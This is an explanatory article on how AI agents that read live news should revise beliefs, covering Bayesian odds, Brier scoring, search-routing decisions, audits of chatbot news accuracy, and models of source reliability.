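# How fast AI agents that read live news should change their beliefs

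## What it means for an agent to update on breaking news

To update is to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. Statisticians and philosophers have studied updating since the eighteenth century, and it is now a practical problem for AI systems that read live news. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on a huge body of text. A *retrieval-equipped agent* is a language model that can search for and read current documents before it answers or acts. Such an agent can learn of a resignation, an earthquake or a ceasefire within minutes of the first report. But first reports are often wrong, and people sometimes plant false ones, so an agent that reads the news early may form a false belief.

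### From the question to the answer

Training stores knowledge in a model by adjusting the many numbers called its parameters. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describe this knowledge as frozen after training, so the model cannot draw on it for yesterday's news. A model's cutoff is the date its training data end. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released on September 1, 2026, has a cutoff of June 2026, and the company will not retire it before September 2027. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a cutoff of April 30, 2026. A model is therefore already out of date when it is released, and becomes more so the longer people use it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of a model that states an actor's current age from memory, which will be wrong if the actor has died since the cutoff.

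Suppose a single newspaper reports at 9:05 a.m. that the finance minister has resigned, and at 9:20 a user asks an agent whether the minister has resigned. The agent first has to decide whether to search at all. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) notes that models with built-in search must decide whether to retrieve anything as well as what to answer. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a question concerns recent events, current prices, or people or organisations whose situation may have changed, or when the user explicitly asks it to look something up. It answers directly when a question concerns settled facts, mathematics or creative writing. Developers can change when the model searches through their instructions or the effort setting. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* says that at higher effort the model is more likely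 to search and check before it answers. In the example, the user's mention of a resignation makes the decision easy, but a user who asks only for the minister's name gives the agent no hint that anything happened that morning.

If the agent searches, it writes a query, and the search service returns results. Their text goes into the context window, which holds everything the model can refer to while it writes. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory. Each result in Anthropic's tool includes a title, an address and the date the site was last updated, which may differ from the date of the event or of its first report. Recent versions of the tool also let the model write code that filters the results before they enter the context. This saves money, but whatever the filter removes never reaches the model.

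The agent then reads the results and either searches again or stops. Anthropic estimates that a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison of several things can take ten or more. Any such loop needs a rule for when to search again, and Tang and colleagues observe that the rule can wrongly skip a search that was needed. On a developing story, the agent may stop at the 9:05 article when another search would have found the ministry's denial. Finally, the agent writes an answer with citations or takes an action, such as sending an alert, selling a bond or editing a web page.

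Reading news does not change the model's parameters. The agent revises its beliefs only within that conversation, and a new conversation starts from the beliefs it had after training. Some products work around this by having the model write notes, which the software inserts at the start of later conversations. These notes can also become outdated, sometimes within days.

### What the agent believes

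A *breaking report* is a published claim, not yet confirmed or refuted, about a very recent event. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) stress that coverage of such events starts out incomplete and changes as facts surface, so a model must judge sources of uncertain quality and reconcile conflicting accounts.

An agent can believe a breaking report in two senses. It can give the claim a high probability when someone asks for a number, or it can commit itself to the claim by asserting it or acting as if it were true. The probability an agent gives does not determine what it asserts. An agent that gives the minister's resignation a probability of 0.40 might write that the minister has resigned, that the minister is still in office, or that one newspaper has reported a resignation which nobody has confirmed. The last is *abstention*,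 which means declining to assert an answer or saying that the matter is still open.

It is reasonable to treat a strong current model's stated probability as its belief, though users mostly see the committed answer and seldom see the number. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the single stated probability with a belief inferred statistically from all of a model's responses to the same case. For the best models, the stated probability recovers over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance; for weak models, it is a much poorer summary. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a way to check whether the stated probability captures the information behind a model's actions. The experimenter records the stated probability, the action and the truth, then tests whether the action still helps to predict the truth once the stated probability is known.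 If it does, the model's choices draw on something that the number leaves out.

### Two errors

An agent can err by keeping an outdated belief or by accepting a false early report. Chatbots have publicly done both, denying real events and repeating false claims. The first error can occur even when the agent searches, because it may find an accurate report and dismiss it for contradicting its training data.

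Guarding against one error tends to increase the other. Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, studies this conflict in a simpler setting, where observations arrive one at a time and the process that generates them changes at an unknown moment. A procedure has to raise an alarm soon after the change but not before it. If it is too strict about avoiding false alarms, it will detect a real change late, as *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) explains, so designers usually limit the risk of false alarms and minimize the delay within that limit. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example of a detector that can either catch a change 60 observations late or, when set to react faster, raise a false alarm at observation 112.

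With the same evidence, an agent that demands more before it believes a report will miss more true reports for a while, and one that demands less will believe more false ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. For example, a signed statement from the minister's office distinguishes a real resignation from a rumour far more reliably than an anonymous post does. An agent that finds the statement improves its judgement more than it could by becoming more or less cautious.

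### Three speeds

"How fast should the agent update?" runs together three quantities that an engineer would set separately.

How soon an agent updates on news depends partly on how often it checks. In the change-detection example, a delay of 60 observations lasts two months if observations come daily and one second if they come sixty to the second. An agent that checks the news only at 9:00 each morning cannot react at 9:20 to something published at 9:05, however well it reasons. Checking is cheap, since Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the cost of processing the text they return. But very frequent checks add little, because an agent that searches every ten seconds will mostly find the same article again.

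The third speed is how far the agent moves its probability on each report it reads. Moving further than the evidence warrants is *overreaction*, and moving less far is *underreaction*. Unlike the other two speeds, this one has a correct value that does not depend on anyone's needs, because probability theory determines the new belief from what the agent believed before and how strong the report's evidence is.

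The remaining speed is how soon the agent speaks or acts, and this one does depend on needs. A 0.40 probability that a dam has failed may justify warning people downstream, while the same probability of a resignation does not justify a headline. An agent can check the news every few minutes, change its belief exactly as much as each report warrants, and still wait to announce anything until the probability reaches 0.95. Another can check once a day and announce whatever it finds, so neither agent is simply fast or slow.

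An *update policy* is a rule for how an agent's beliefs, statements and actions change in response to incoming reports. Two people who disagree about whether an agent should be "quick to update" may be arguing about different parts of its policy.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The correct size of a revision comes from Bayes' rule, and the odds form of the rule is the easiest to use by hand. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.10 corresponds to odds of 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule,

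posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The *prior* is the probability an agent assigns to a claim before seeing the evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability it assigns afterward. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a positive medical test, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, and a newspaper can be treated the same way.

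Suppose a newspaper reports that the finance minister resigned this morning. The minister has been in trouble all week, and before reading the report the agent gave a resignation this morning a probability of 0.10. If the minister did resign, there is a 0.60 chance that the newspaper would have reported it by now, compared with a 0.10 chance that it would have run such a report by mistake, on a bad tip or a misunderstanding, if the minister did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.10 = 6. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 6 gives odds of 6/9, which is a probability of 6/15, or 0.40.

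Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 mornings like this one, the minister resigns on 100, and the newspaper reports it on 60 of those. The newspaper also falsely reports a resignation on 90 of the other 900 mornings. So 60 of its 150 reports, or 40%, are true. The report therefore raises the probability of a resignation from 10% to 40%, which means the claim is still more likely false than true.

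With a prior of 0.50, the same report would raise the probability to 0.86, and with a prior of 0.01, it would raise it to only 0.06. This is why extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, a maxim that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* includes in its account of evidence. The encyclopedia's entry on Bayes' theorem gives an example with real figures. An American picked at random had a 0.00873 probability of dying during 2000. Learning that the person was 75 or older, which is evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten, raises that probability to only 0.082.

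The agent has to estimate the likelihood ratio for a news report, including how often the source would publish the claim if it were false. The estimate will be rough, but even rough bounds help. If the ratio for the newspaper is between 3 and 10, a prior of 0.1 rises to between 0.25 and 0.53, so the agent should neither ignore the report nor treat it as settled fact.

When reports are independent of one another, given the truth of the matter, their likelihood ratios multiply. A matching report from a second newspaper with the same record and its own informant would raise the odds of a resignation from 6/9 to 36/9, a probability of 0.80. Over the same 1,000 mornings, an agent that announces a resignation after one report announces 60 real ones and 90 false ones, and misses 40. An agent that waits for both newspapers announces 36 real ones and 9 false ones, and misses 64. Waiting cuts false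 announcements by nine tenths, but leaves 24 more real resignations not yet announced. The figures for two newspapers assume that the second did not copy the first.

### The Brier score

The usual measure for comparing the quality of agents' probabilities is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.40 that the minister has resigned scores (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36 if the minister has resigned and (0 − 0.40)² = 0.16 if not.

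The score reliably separates good forecasters from bad ones only over many cases, because a reckless forecast sometimes turns out to be right. Suppose three agents have read the newspaper's report. One ignores it and stays at 0.10, one follows Bayes' rule to 0.40, and one jumps to 0.95.

| Probability after the report | Score if the minister resigned | Score if not | Average, when 40% of such reports are true |
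|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.54 |

If a fraction *p* of such reports are true and the agent always states probability *q*, its average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term, here 0.24, is the uncertainty that remains after reading the report, and the agent cannot remove it by responding differently to that report alone. The second term is the penalty for stating anything other than *p*, which is 0.09 for the agent that did not update and about 0.30 for the agent that made a large update.

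The Brier score is thus a good measure of how far an agent moves. But it doesn't account for the consequences of an error, so it can't be used to decide when a probability is high enough to justify a warning or a sale. It also measures promptness only if the scorer chooses the moment carefully. Suppose the minister did resign and confirms it at noon. At 12:05, an agent that read the first report and an agent that read no news until noon can both state a probability of 1 and score 0. If they are scored at 9:20 instead, the first gets 0.36 and the second, still at its prior, gets 0.81.

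## Whether the agent searches and what it finds

An agent that never sees a report answers from its prior, which may be a year or more old.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On the morning of January 3, 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, examined the pictures that spread on social media and found that many were fake (*Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*), but the White House had confirmed the operation itself.

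Hours after the raid, Wired magazine asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, called the question's premise unsupported, named Maduro as president "as of late 2025", and suggested that claims to the contrary came from misinformation. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University recounts the episode in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its staff put Wired's question to ChatGPT again on January 5, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly.

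The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained it in two days, so the Tow Center attributed the error to inconsistent decisions about when to search. One question on each day is too few to show how often ChatGPT searched, and more coverage was available by January 5. But the announcement was already hours old when Wired asked, so a search would very probably have found it.

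Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a cutoff and reminded readers that chatbots are likely to have old information. That leaves users to guess when an answer is out of date. The Tow Center objected that companies advertise web search as the solution to old training data, so it is "a product defect" if the search fails to run on a plain question about current events. On this view, the company has to make sure that the search runs. The Tow Center has the better case, because ChatGPT's answer of January 5 came from a model with the same old training data.

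A chatbot that cannot search can abstain instead of denying a claim, by answering that its information ends in September 2024. Companies give their models different instructions on this point, and Suzgun and colleagues quote two of them. In their published instructions, Anthropic tells Claude to explain that it often cannot know about events after its cutoff, whereas xAI tells Grok that its knowledge has no strict cutoff.

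### Search routing

*Search routing* is the decision whether to search. Most chatbots do not search on every question, because live search costs money and delays the answer. Companies do not disclose the signals they use to decide, and some of these have little to do with the age of the model's knowledge. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the Maduro question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it.

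*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested when models choose to search, using 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. They searched 98 to 99% of the time when a news question contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", and 77 to 82% of the time when it didn't. Mistral Small, a smaller model, searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it was right 38 times out of 39 when it did. On most of the rest it chose the option "not enough information". The comparison between models is shaky because a programming error kept GPT-5 mini from receiving the instruction to search sparingly that Mistral received. The error cannot explain the effect of time cues, which appears within each of the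 three models.

Many questions about current facts contain no such cue. In late May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, journalists asked chatbots "Who is the Pope?" ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis in answers collected for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a review the EBU ran with the BBC. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer and linked to Wikipedia, so failing to search cannot have been its only error.

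Models also differ widely in how readily they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the opening messages of the same 1,000 real conversations. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58%, Grok-4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Developers' instructions account for some of the variation. When OpenAI's o4-mini was given the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 messages instead of 634. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the instructions written for o4-mini raised its count only from 140 to 169, so most of the difference between those two comes from the models themselves.

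More searching did not reliably produce better answers. Amani and colleagues reran the prompts on which each model had searched, this time with search off. An AI judge's rating of GPT-5.3-chat's factual accuracy fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched the most, scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. These were everyday conversations, many of them unrelated to news. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which no search can help, for instance because nobody knows the answer. Noisy or irrelevant results can then lead a model to answer when it should abstain. This is a risk with breaking news, because often nobody knows the answer when a story first appears.

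On news questions, skipping a needed search is much worse than running an unneeded one. It can lead the agent to flatly deny a real event, while an unneeded search does little harm beyond a few seconds' delay and some risk of confusion. An update policy should therefore have the agent search whenever the answer could have changed since its training cutoff, however the user words the question. That includes every question about who holds an office, what something costs or how many people have died.

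### The Stanford audit

Suzgun and colleagues tested how well six chatbots answer news questions with search switched on. From February 9 to 22, 2026, they took each day's reports from six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned the reports into 25 multiple-choice questions per service per day, each with five options. Every chatbot answered all 2,100 questions, which were about details such as a figure, a date or a place. One was which city had hosted the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia.

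The researchers also gave four of the chatbots questions with a false premise. The table shows both sets of results.

| Chatbot | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, false-premise questions | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
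| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

The scores on ordinary questions are high by past standards. In 2022 the best search-equipped systems got roughly 60% on RealTimeQA, a test built from weekly news quizzes. But multiple choice raises scores, because a chatbot can eliminate options it knows to be wrong. On one day's questions in April, accuracy fell from 87% with options to about 71% without them. The drop ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, and the ranking of the chatbots did not change.

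The researchers turned off search for the US and Canada questions to measure how much it contributed to the chatbots' performance. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The chatbots still answered 51 to 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing, because much of each day's news concerns people and disputes already in the training data. An old prior therefore helps with a new development in a familiar story, but much less with an event like the Maduro raid, which broke sharply with earlier events.

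Most of the wrong answers came from what the search returned. Three AI judges sorted all 1,497 of them by cause. In 38.8%, the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in another 32.7% it had found a page on the same topic with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right page. These shares are approximate, since all three judges agreed on just over half the cases. For example, one question asked about the previous year's US tariff revenue, which the BBC put at $240 billion. Gemini 3 Pro answered $320 billion because it had found a report that counted customs and excise duties together. It reported that source correctly, so better reading would not have helped.

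Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, against 89 to 91% for the other five services. The models read Hindi well enough, but their searches often led to English pages on the same subject, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, describes a question about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, but the chatbot found an English industry site with a figure of 10 to 12% and answered 10%. Part of the accuracy gap comes from BBC Hindi's heavier coverage of local stories, which chatbots handle badly in any language, and the researchers' use of American servers may have widened it. The weakness matters most for an agent that follows breaking news when local reporters are the first to cover an event.

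Each false-premise question changed one detail of a real story. For example, the BBC had described the nine people killed in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and a question asked who the six survivors were. The options included the description of the dead, but the correct choice was that there was not enough information. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues attribute such errors to the start of the search, when the model treats the user's account as fact and looks for material that fits it. As the table shows, Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises but often still picked a wrong option, while Grok 4 detected fewer but recovered the facts more often.

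ChatGPT made the opposite error in the Maduro case by rejecting a true premise. Training a chatbot to challenge its users more would make it accept fewer false premises but reject more true ones. It can guard against both errors by searching to find out whether the user's premise is true.

The audit's main limitation is that it relies on BBC pages, which are easy to find and which editors check before publication. The facts also spread quickly to other outlets. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 almost never cited the BBC, which restricts AI companies' access to its site, but they answered 90% and 85% of the questions correctly. The audit therefore measures how well chatbots find published details some hours after an event, not how they do in the first minutes, when the only report may be wrong.

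The questions also removed much of the difficulty of deciding whether to search. Each one gave the day's date, which is the kind of cue that prompts a model to search, and Wired's experience suggests that chatbots do worse when they have to recognise for themselves that a question is about the news. Some of the results rest on small samples. The comparison without answer options covers a single day, and the false-premise test covers four days of English-language news with 100 questions per chatbot. Newer models have since succeeded all six of those tested.

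### Fast-moving stories

The EBU and BBC review used open-ended questions, many of which came from real audiences. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, collected in late May and early June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

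Answers about fast-changing stories had the most problems. Excluding sourcing faults, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 47% of answers to a question about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The trade-war question also calls for interpretation, so speed alone may not explain its high rate. The earthquake question is better evidence of the effect of speed because it asks for a single number.

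That number was hard to get right even though the earthquake was no longer a developing story when the journalists asked. A death toll rises for days or weeks, and the older figures stay online beside the latest one. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, observed that the assistants often combined articles published at different times into one misleading account. So an agent can search promptly, find reporting that was accurate when published, and still be out of date unless it checks when each article appeared.

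Denials of real events turned up here as well. After their spacecraft malfunctioned, two NASA astronauts spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why the astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested that science fiction films might have confused the user. The assistants also seldom declined to answer, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions. The news-rating company NewsGuard found the same trend in its own audits.

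The reviewed products ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they were already improving. In the BBC's own share of the tests, the proportion of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* later covered newer products and a different mix of questions. The company put 3,136 prompts to four leading chatbots, and experts judged the 12,542 answers. The study found that 90% of the answers about the coming US midterm elections were materially flawed by a factual error, a partisan slant or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Nearly 36% had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

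An election campaign moves fast, but it also attracts partisan sources, so these figures do not isolate the effect of speed. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that chatbots have particular trouble with breaking stories that have little online coverage. This is plausible, but it seems to be the reporter's general remark rather than one of the study's measurements. The article also relays a finding that the most polished answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors, which matters to anyone who checks an agent's work.

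### When fresh news improves a forecast

Forecasting tests can measure how much a search improves an agent's probabilities, using the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents research each question independently, choosing each new query based on what the last one found. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among the agents and runs further searches to resolve them.

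In August 2025 the researchers ran the system on questions from a live prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and hid the market's prices from it. On the 64 questions that closed by August 26, the system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Always answering 0.5 would have scored a better 0.25, so without search the system must have been confidently wrong on many questions. The sample is small, but the gap is very large. On 1,750 questions that were still open, the forecasts made with search were also much closer to the market's prices than those made without it.

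Earlier studies had found no such benefit. In 2024 Karger and colleagues, who created the test collection ForecastBench, reported that their best language-model forecaster did not search, and that adding search made forecasts worse. Alur and colleagues attribute this partly to crude searching. In the earlier systems, a model typically wrote a few queries at the start and could not follow up on the results. When Alur and colleagues imitated this method with the weaker of two search services, the score on ForecastBench barely improved, from 0.123 without search to 0.122. The score improved to 0.114 when the model used the better service and chose its queries as it went along.

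The earlier studies had also shown the models the market's price. Traders read the news, so a price already contains much of what a search would find. Alur and colleagues separated the two on the ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets:

| What the model received | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither price nor search | 0.116 |
| Price only | 0.103 |
| Search only | 0.085 |
| Price and search | 0.075 |

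The market price alone improved the model's performance about 42% as much as search alone did. Once the model had seen the price, a poor search added little, but a good one still helped. Most breaking reports have no market, so the agent has to find the news on its own.

Tests on past questions can be unreliable because a search engine may return an article written after the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results revealed later information. Even with a deliberately harsh correction for these leaks, the average score worsened by only 0.55%. The live test avoided this problem because the outcomes did not yet exist.

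Search cut the Brier score by 7% on ForecastBench and by 72% on the live questions that closed, probably because models without search were missing more news on the live questions. The ForecastBench questions date from July 2024 and the live ones from August 2025. The training data of a model such as OpenAI's o3 end in May 2024, about two months before the first set and more than fourteen months before the second. Missing news is only one source of forecasting error, since a model can also read relevant news and fail to reflect it in its forecast.

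## Weighing a report by the reliability of its source

An agent that has found a report must decide how much weight to give it. In the finance minister example, the agent knew how often the newspaper would report a real resignation and how often it would report one that hadn't happened. In practice, an agent seldom has such figures, especially for a site it has never read before. *Source reliability* is how closely a source's reports match the truth. Because the agent is usually unsure of it, a single report should change its beliefs about both the event and the source.

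### The Bovens and Hartmann model

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a simple model of source reliability in 2003. In this model, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and says "yes" with a fixed probability whatever the facts are. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) describe the model in *Formal models of source reliability* and defend it as a minimal picture a reader can form of an unknown source.

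Suppose that after a week of floods an agent assigns probability *h* = 0.02 to a certain dam having failed. A local news site then reports that it has. The agent thinks the site is reliable with probability *r* = 0.8. If the site is unreliable, it would report a failure anyway with probability *a* = 0.1.

If the dam has failed, a reliable site reports it for certain and an unreliable one reports it with probability *a*. The probability of the report is therefore

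*r* + (1 − *r*)*a* = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the dam is intact, only an unreliable site would report a failure, so the probability is

(1 − *r*)*a* = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

The likelihood ratio is 0.82/0.02 = 41. The prior odds of 1 to 49 become 41 to 49, which is a probability of 0.46.

The agent can also use Bayes' rule to update its trust in the site. A reliable site reports a failure only if one has happened, so it reports one with a probability of 0.02. An unreliable site reports one with a probability of 0.1. The likelihood ratio for reliability is *h*/*a* = 0.2, so the odds that the site is reliable fall from 4 to 1 to 0.8 to 1, and the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.44.

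Counting cases confirms both figures. In 10,000 such cases, the dam fails in 200. The site is reliable in 160 of those and reports all of them. It is unreliable in the other 40 and reports 4. The dam stays intact in 9,800 cases. The site is unreliable in 1,960 of these and raises 196 false alarms. That makes 360 reports, of which 164 are true and 160 come from a reliable site.

A report can raise belief in a claim and lower trust in its source without contradiction. This report raises belief in the dam's failure because it is far more likely if the dam has failed than if it hasn't. It lowers trust in the site because unreliable sites are more likely to publish such a report than reliable ones, which rarely have a dam failure to report. The loss of trust is provisional. If engineers confirm the failure, trust in the site rises to 0.80/0.82, or 0.98, and if they find the dam intact, it falls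 to zero. The current trust of 0.44 is the average of those two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

People reason in roughly this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", attributed either to a clinical nurse specialist or to a drug addict. Participants gave more weight to claims from sources they considered reliable and lowered their opinion of a source that made an unexpected claim. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found experimental support for Bovens and Hartmann's account.

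### The chance of a false "yes"

In this model, a report always raises belief in the event as long as *r* is above zero. Trust falls only when *h* is less than *a*, that is, when the event is less probable than a baseless report of it. The result therefore depends heavily on *a*, as the dam example shows when everything else stays the same:

| *a* | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the dam failed | Trust in the site |
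|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 401 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 201 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 41 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Merdes and colleagues follow Bovens and Hartmann in setting *a* to 0.5 by default. This suits a witness who answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. It suits news badly, because a source would lose trust whenever it reported anything with a prior probability below one half, which includes most news worth reporting.

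An agent should set *a* for the particular claim as well as for the source, because the right value depends on how specific the claim is. Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, recalls the philosopher John Earman's example of a witness who says that John Doe won the lottery. Even if the witness is often wrong, it matters how likely he was to name John Doe by mistake instead of somebody else. Similarly, a careless site could have made up a failure at any of hundreds of dams, so *a* is small for a dam that nobody was discussing. It is much larger if a rumour about that dam has been circulating all morning, or if somebody would profit from the story.

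Bovens and Hartmann had earlier considered a source known only to be better than chance. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, they suggested averaging the resulting belief over all possible ratios of the source's false-report rate to its true-report rate. By this method, one report from such a source raises the probability of the dam failure from 0.02 to only about 0.08.

The model's weakest assumption is that a reliable source never errs. If a source confirms a claim, then denies it, then confirms it again, the model treats the source as worthless, and belief in the claim returns to the prior. This is wrong for a developing story, because a careful newsroom corrects itself. An agent that follows live news needs to represent degrees of reliability and have a way to learn them.

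### Scoring sources once the facts are known

The safer way to learn how reliable a source is is *outcome-based updating*, or comparing its past reports with what turned out to be true. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) gives the example of a new pregnancy test. The manufacturer tries it on many women, waits to see who was pregnant, and counts the true and false positives.

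A common way to estimate a news source's reliability is to start with a few imaginary reports and add the real ones. If the agent begins as though it had seen two correct reports and one wrong one, its initial trust in the source is 2/3. This starting assumption matters less as real reports accumulate. After nine correct reports out of ten, trust is (2 + 9)/(3 + 10), or 0.85, and after 90 out of 100 it is 0.89.

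Rough estimates of a source's reliability are often good enough when an agent has hundreds of reports to draw on. Hahn and colleagues point out that beliefs still converge on the truth when an agent misjudges the quality of its evidence, provided that the pieces of evidence are independent and the agent is right about which way each of them points. In the first minutes of a story, however, the agent may have only one or two reports, so an error in weighing them directly distorts its beliefs.

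Outcome-based updating can't score a source on claims that are never settled. A court, for example, may hear a witness only once, about an event that nobody can observe again. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, also raise the philosophical difficulty that the method treats the final observation as certain, even though that observation needs justifying too. They accept the distinction between outcomes and beliefs for practical purposes. With news, it is usually clear in practice what counts as an outcome, such as whether a minister is in office or a dam is standing. But the agent has to wait for that evidence before it scores any source, because scoring sources against what most outlets believe at the time is not outcome-based updating.

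### Trusting sources that agree

The alternative is *belief-based updating*, in which the agent trusts a source more when the source agrees with what the agent already believes, and less when it disagrees. It doesn't require known outcomes, so an agent can use it from the first report. The fall in trust after the dam report was an update of this kind. The method is correct when applied once with sensible numbers. It causes errors when the agent applies it repeatedly and treats its belief and its trust as separate quantities, even though both came from the same reports.

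The philosopher Erik Olsson's model from 2011 shows how this happens. It gives each source a probability distribution over possible degrees of reliability *x*, from 0 for a consistent liar to 1 for a perfect source. If the mean of that distribution is *M*, a "yes" multiplies the odds of the claim by *M*/(1 − *M*). The agent also reweights every possible *x* by

*xh* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *h*),

which is the probability that a source of that quality would say yes, given the agent's current belief *h*. When *h* is above one half, a "yes" shifts the weight towards high reliability and a "no" shifts it towards low.

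Suppose the agent starts at 0.5 on some claim and has a mean trust of 0.67 in each of two outlets. The first outlet affirms the claim three times, and nobody checks its reports. Belief in the claim rises to 0.90, and trust in the outlet rises to 0.75 only because its reports agree with the belief they created. The second outlet then denies the claim. Belief falls to 0.82, but trust in the second outlet falls too, to 0.54. A second denial lowers belief to 0.80 and trust to 0.47. Since that trust is below one half, the agent treats the outlet as more often wrong than right, and a third denial *raises* its belief to 0.82. If the outlets had reported in the opposite order, the agent would have ended up thinking the claim was probably false.

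A full Bayesian calculation gives the same result whatever order the reports arrive in, because it keeps them all and recomputes everything from the original priors, including the links between belief and trust. But Merdes and colleagues show that the agent then interprets every report using its initial trust in the source, however many reports arrive, and that its revised trust plays no part in its final belief about the claim. The full calculation cannot determine how reliable a source is from that source's unchecked assertions.

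In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations to measure the harm done by misjudging evidence and to compare ways of estimating its quality. Merdes and colleagues extended this work to a step-by-step version of the Bovens and Hartmann model. Each simulated agent received ten reports from one source about a claim that was either true or false. The researchers varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1 and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. They compared agents that revised their trust in the source with one that assumed a reliability of 0.66 throughout.

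The agents that revised their trust were hardly more accurate than the one that never did. None of them recognised a consistent liar, because an agent that starts out trusting a source a little takes its consistent lies as confirmation. The Olsson agent did better against liars when the researchers told it how often such claims were true. But when such claims were very rarely or very often true and the source was good, this knowledge made it less accurate than the agent with fixed trust, because its expectations were so strong that it nearly ignored the reports. Breaking news is often a good source reporting something very rare, so for agents that read live news this failure matters more than the average result.

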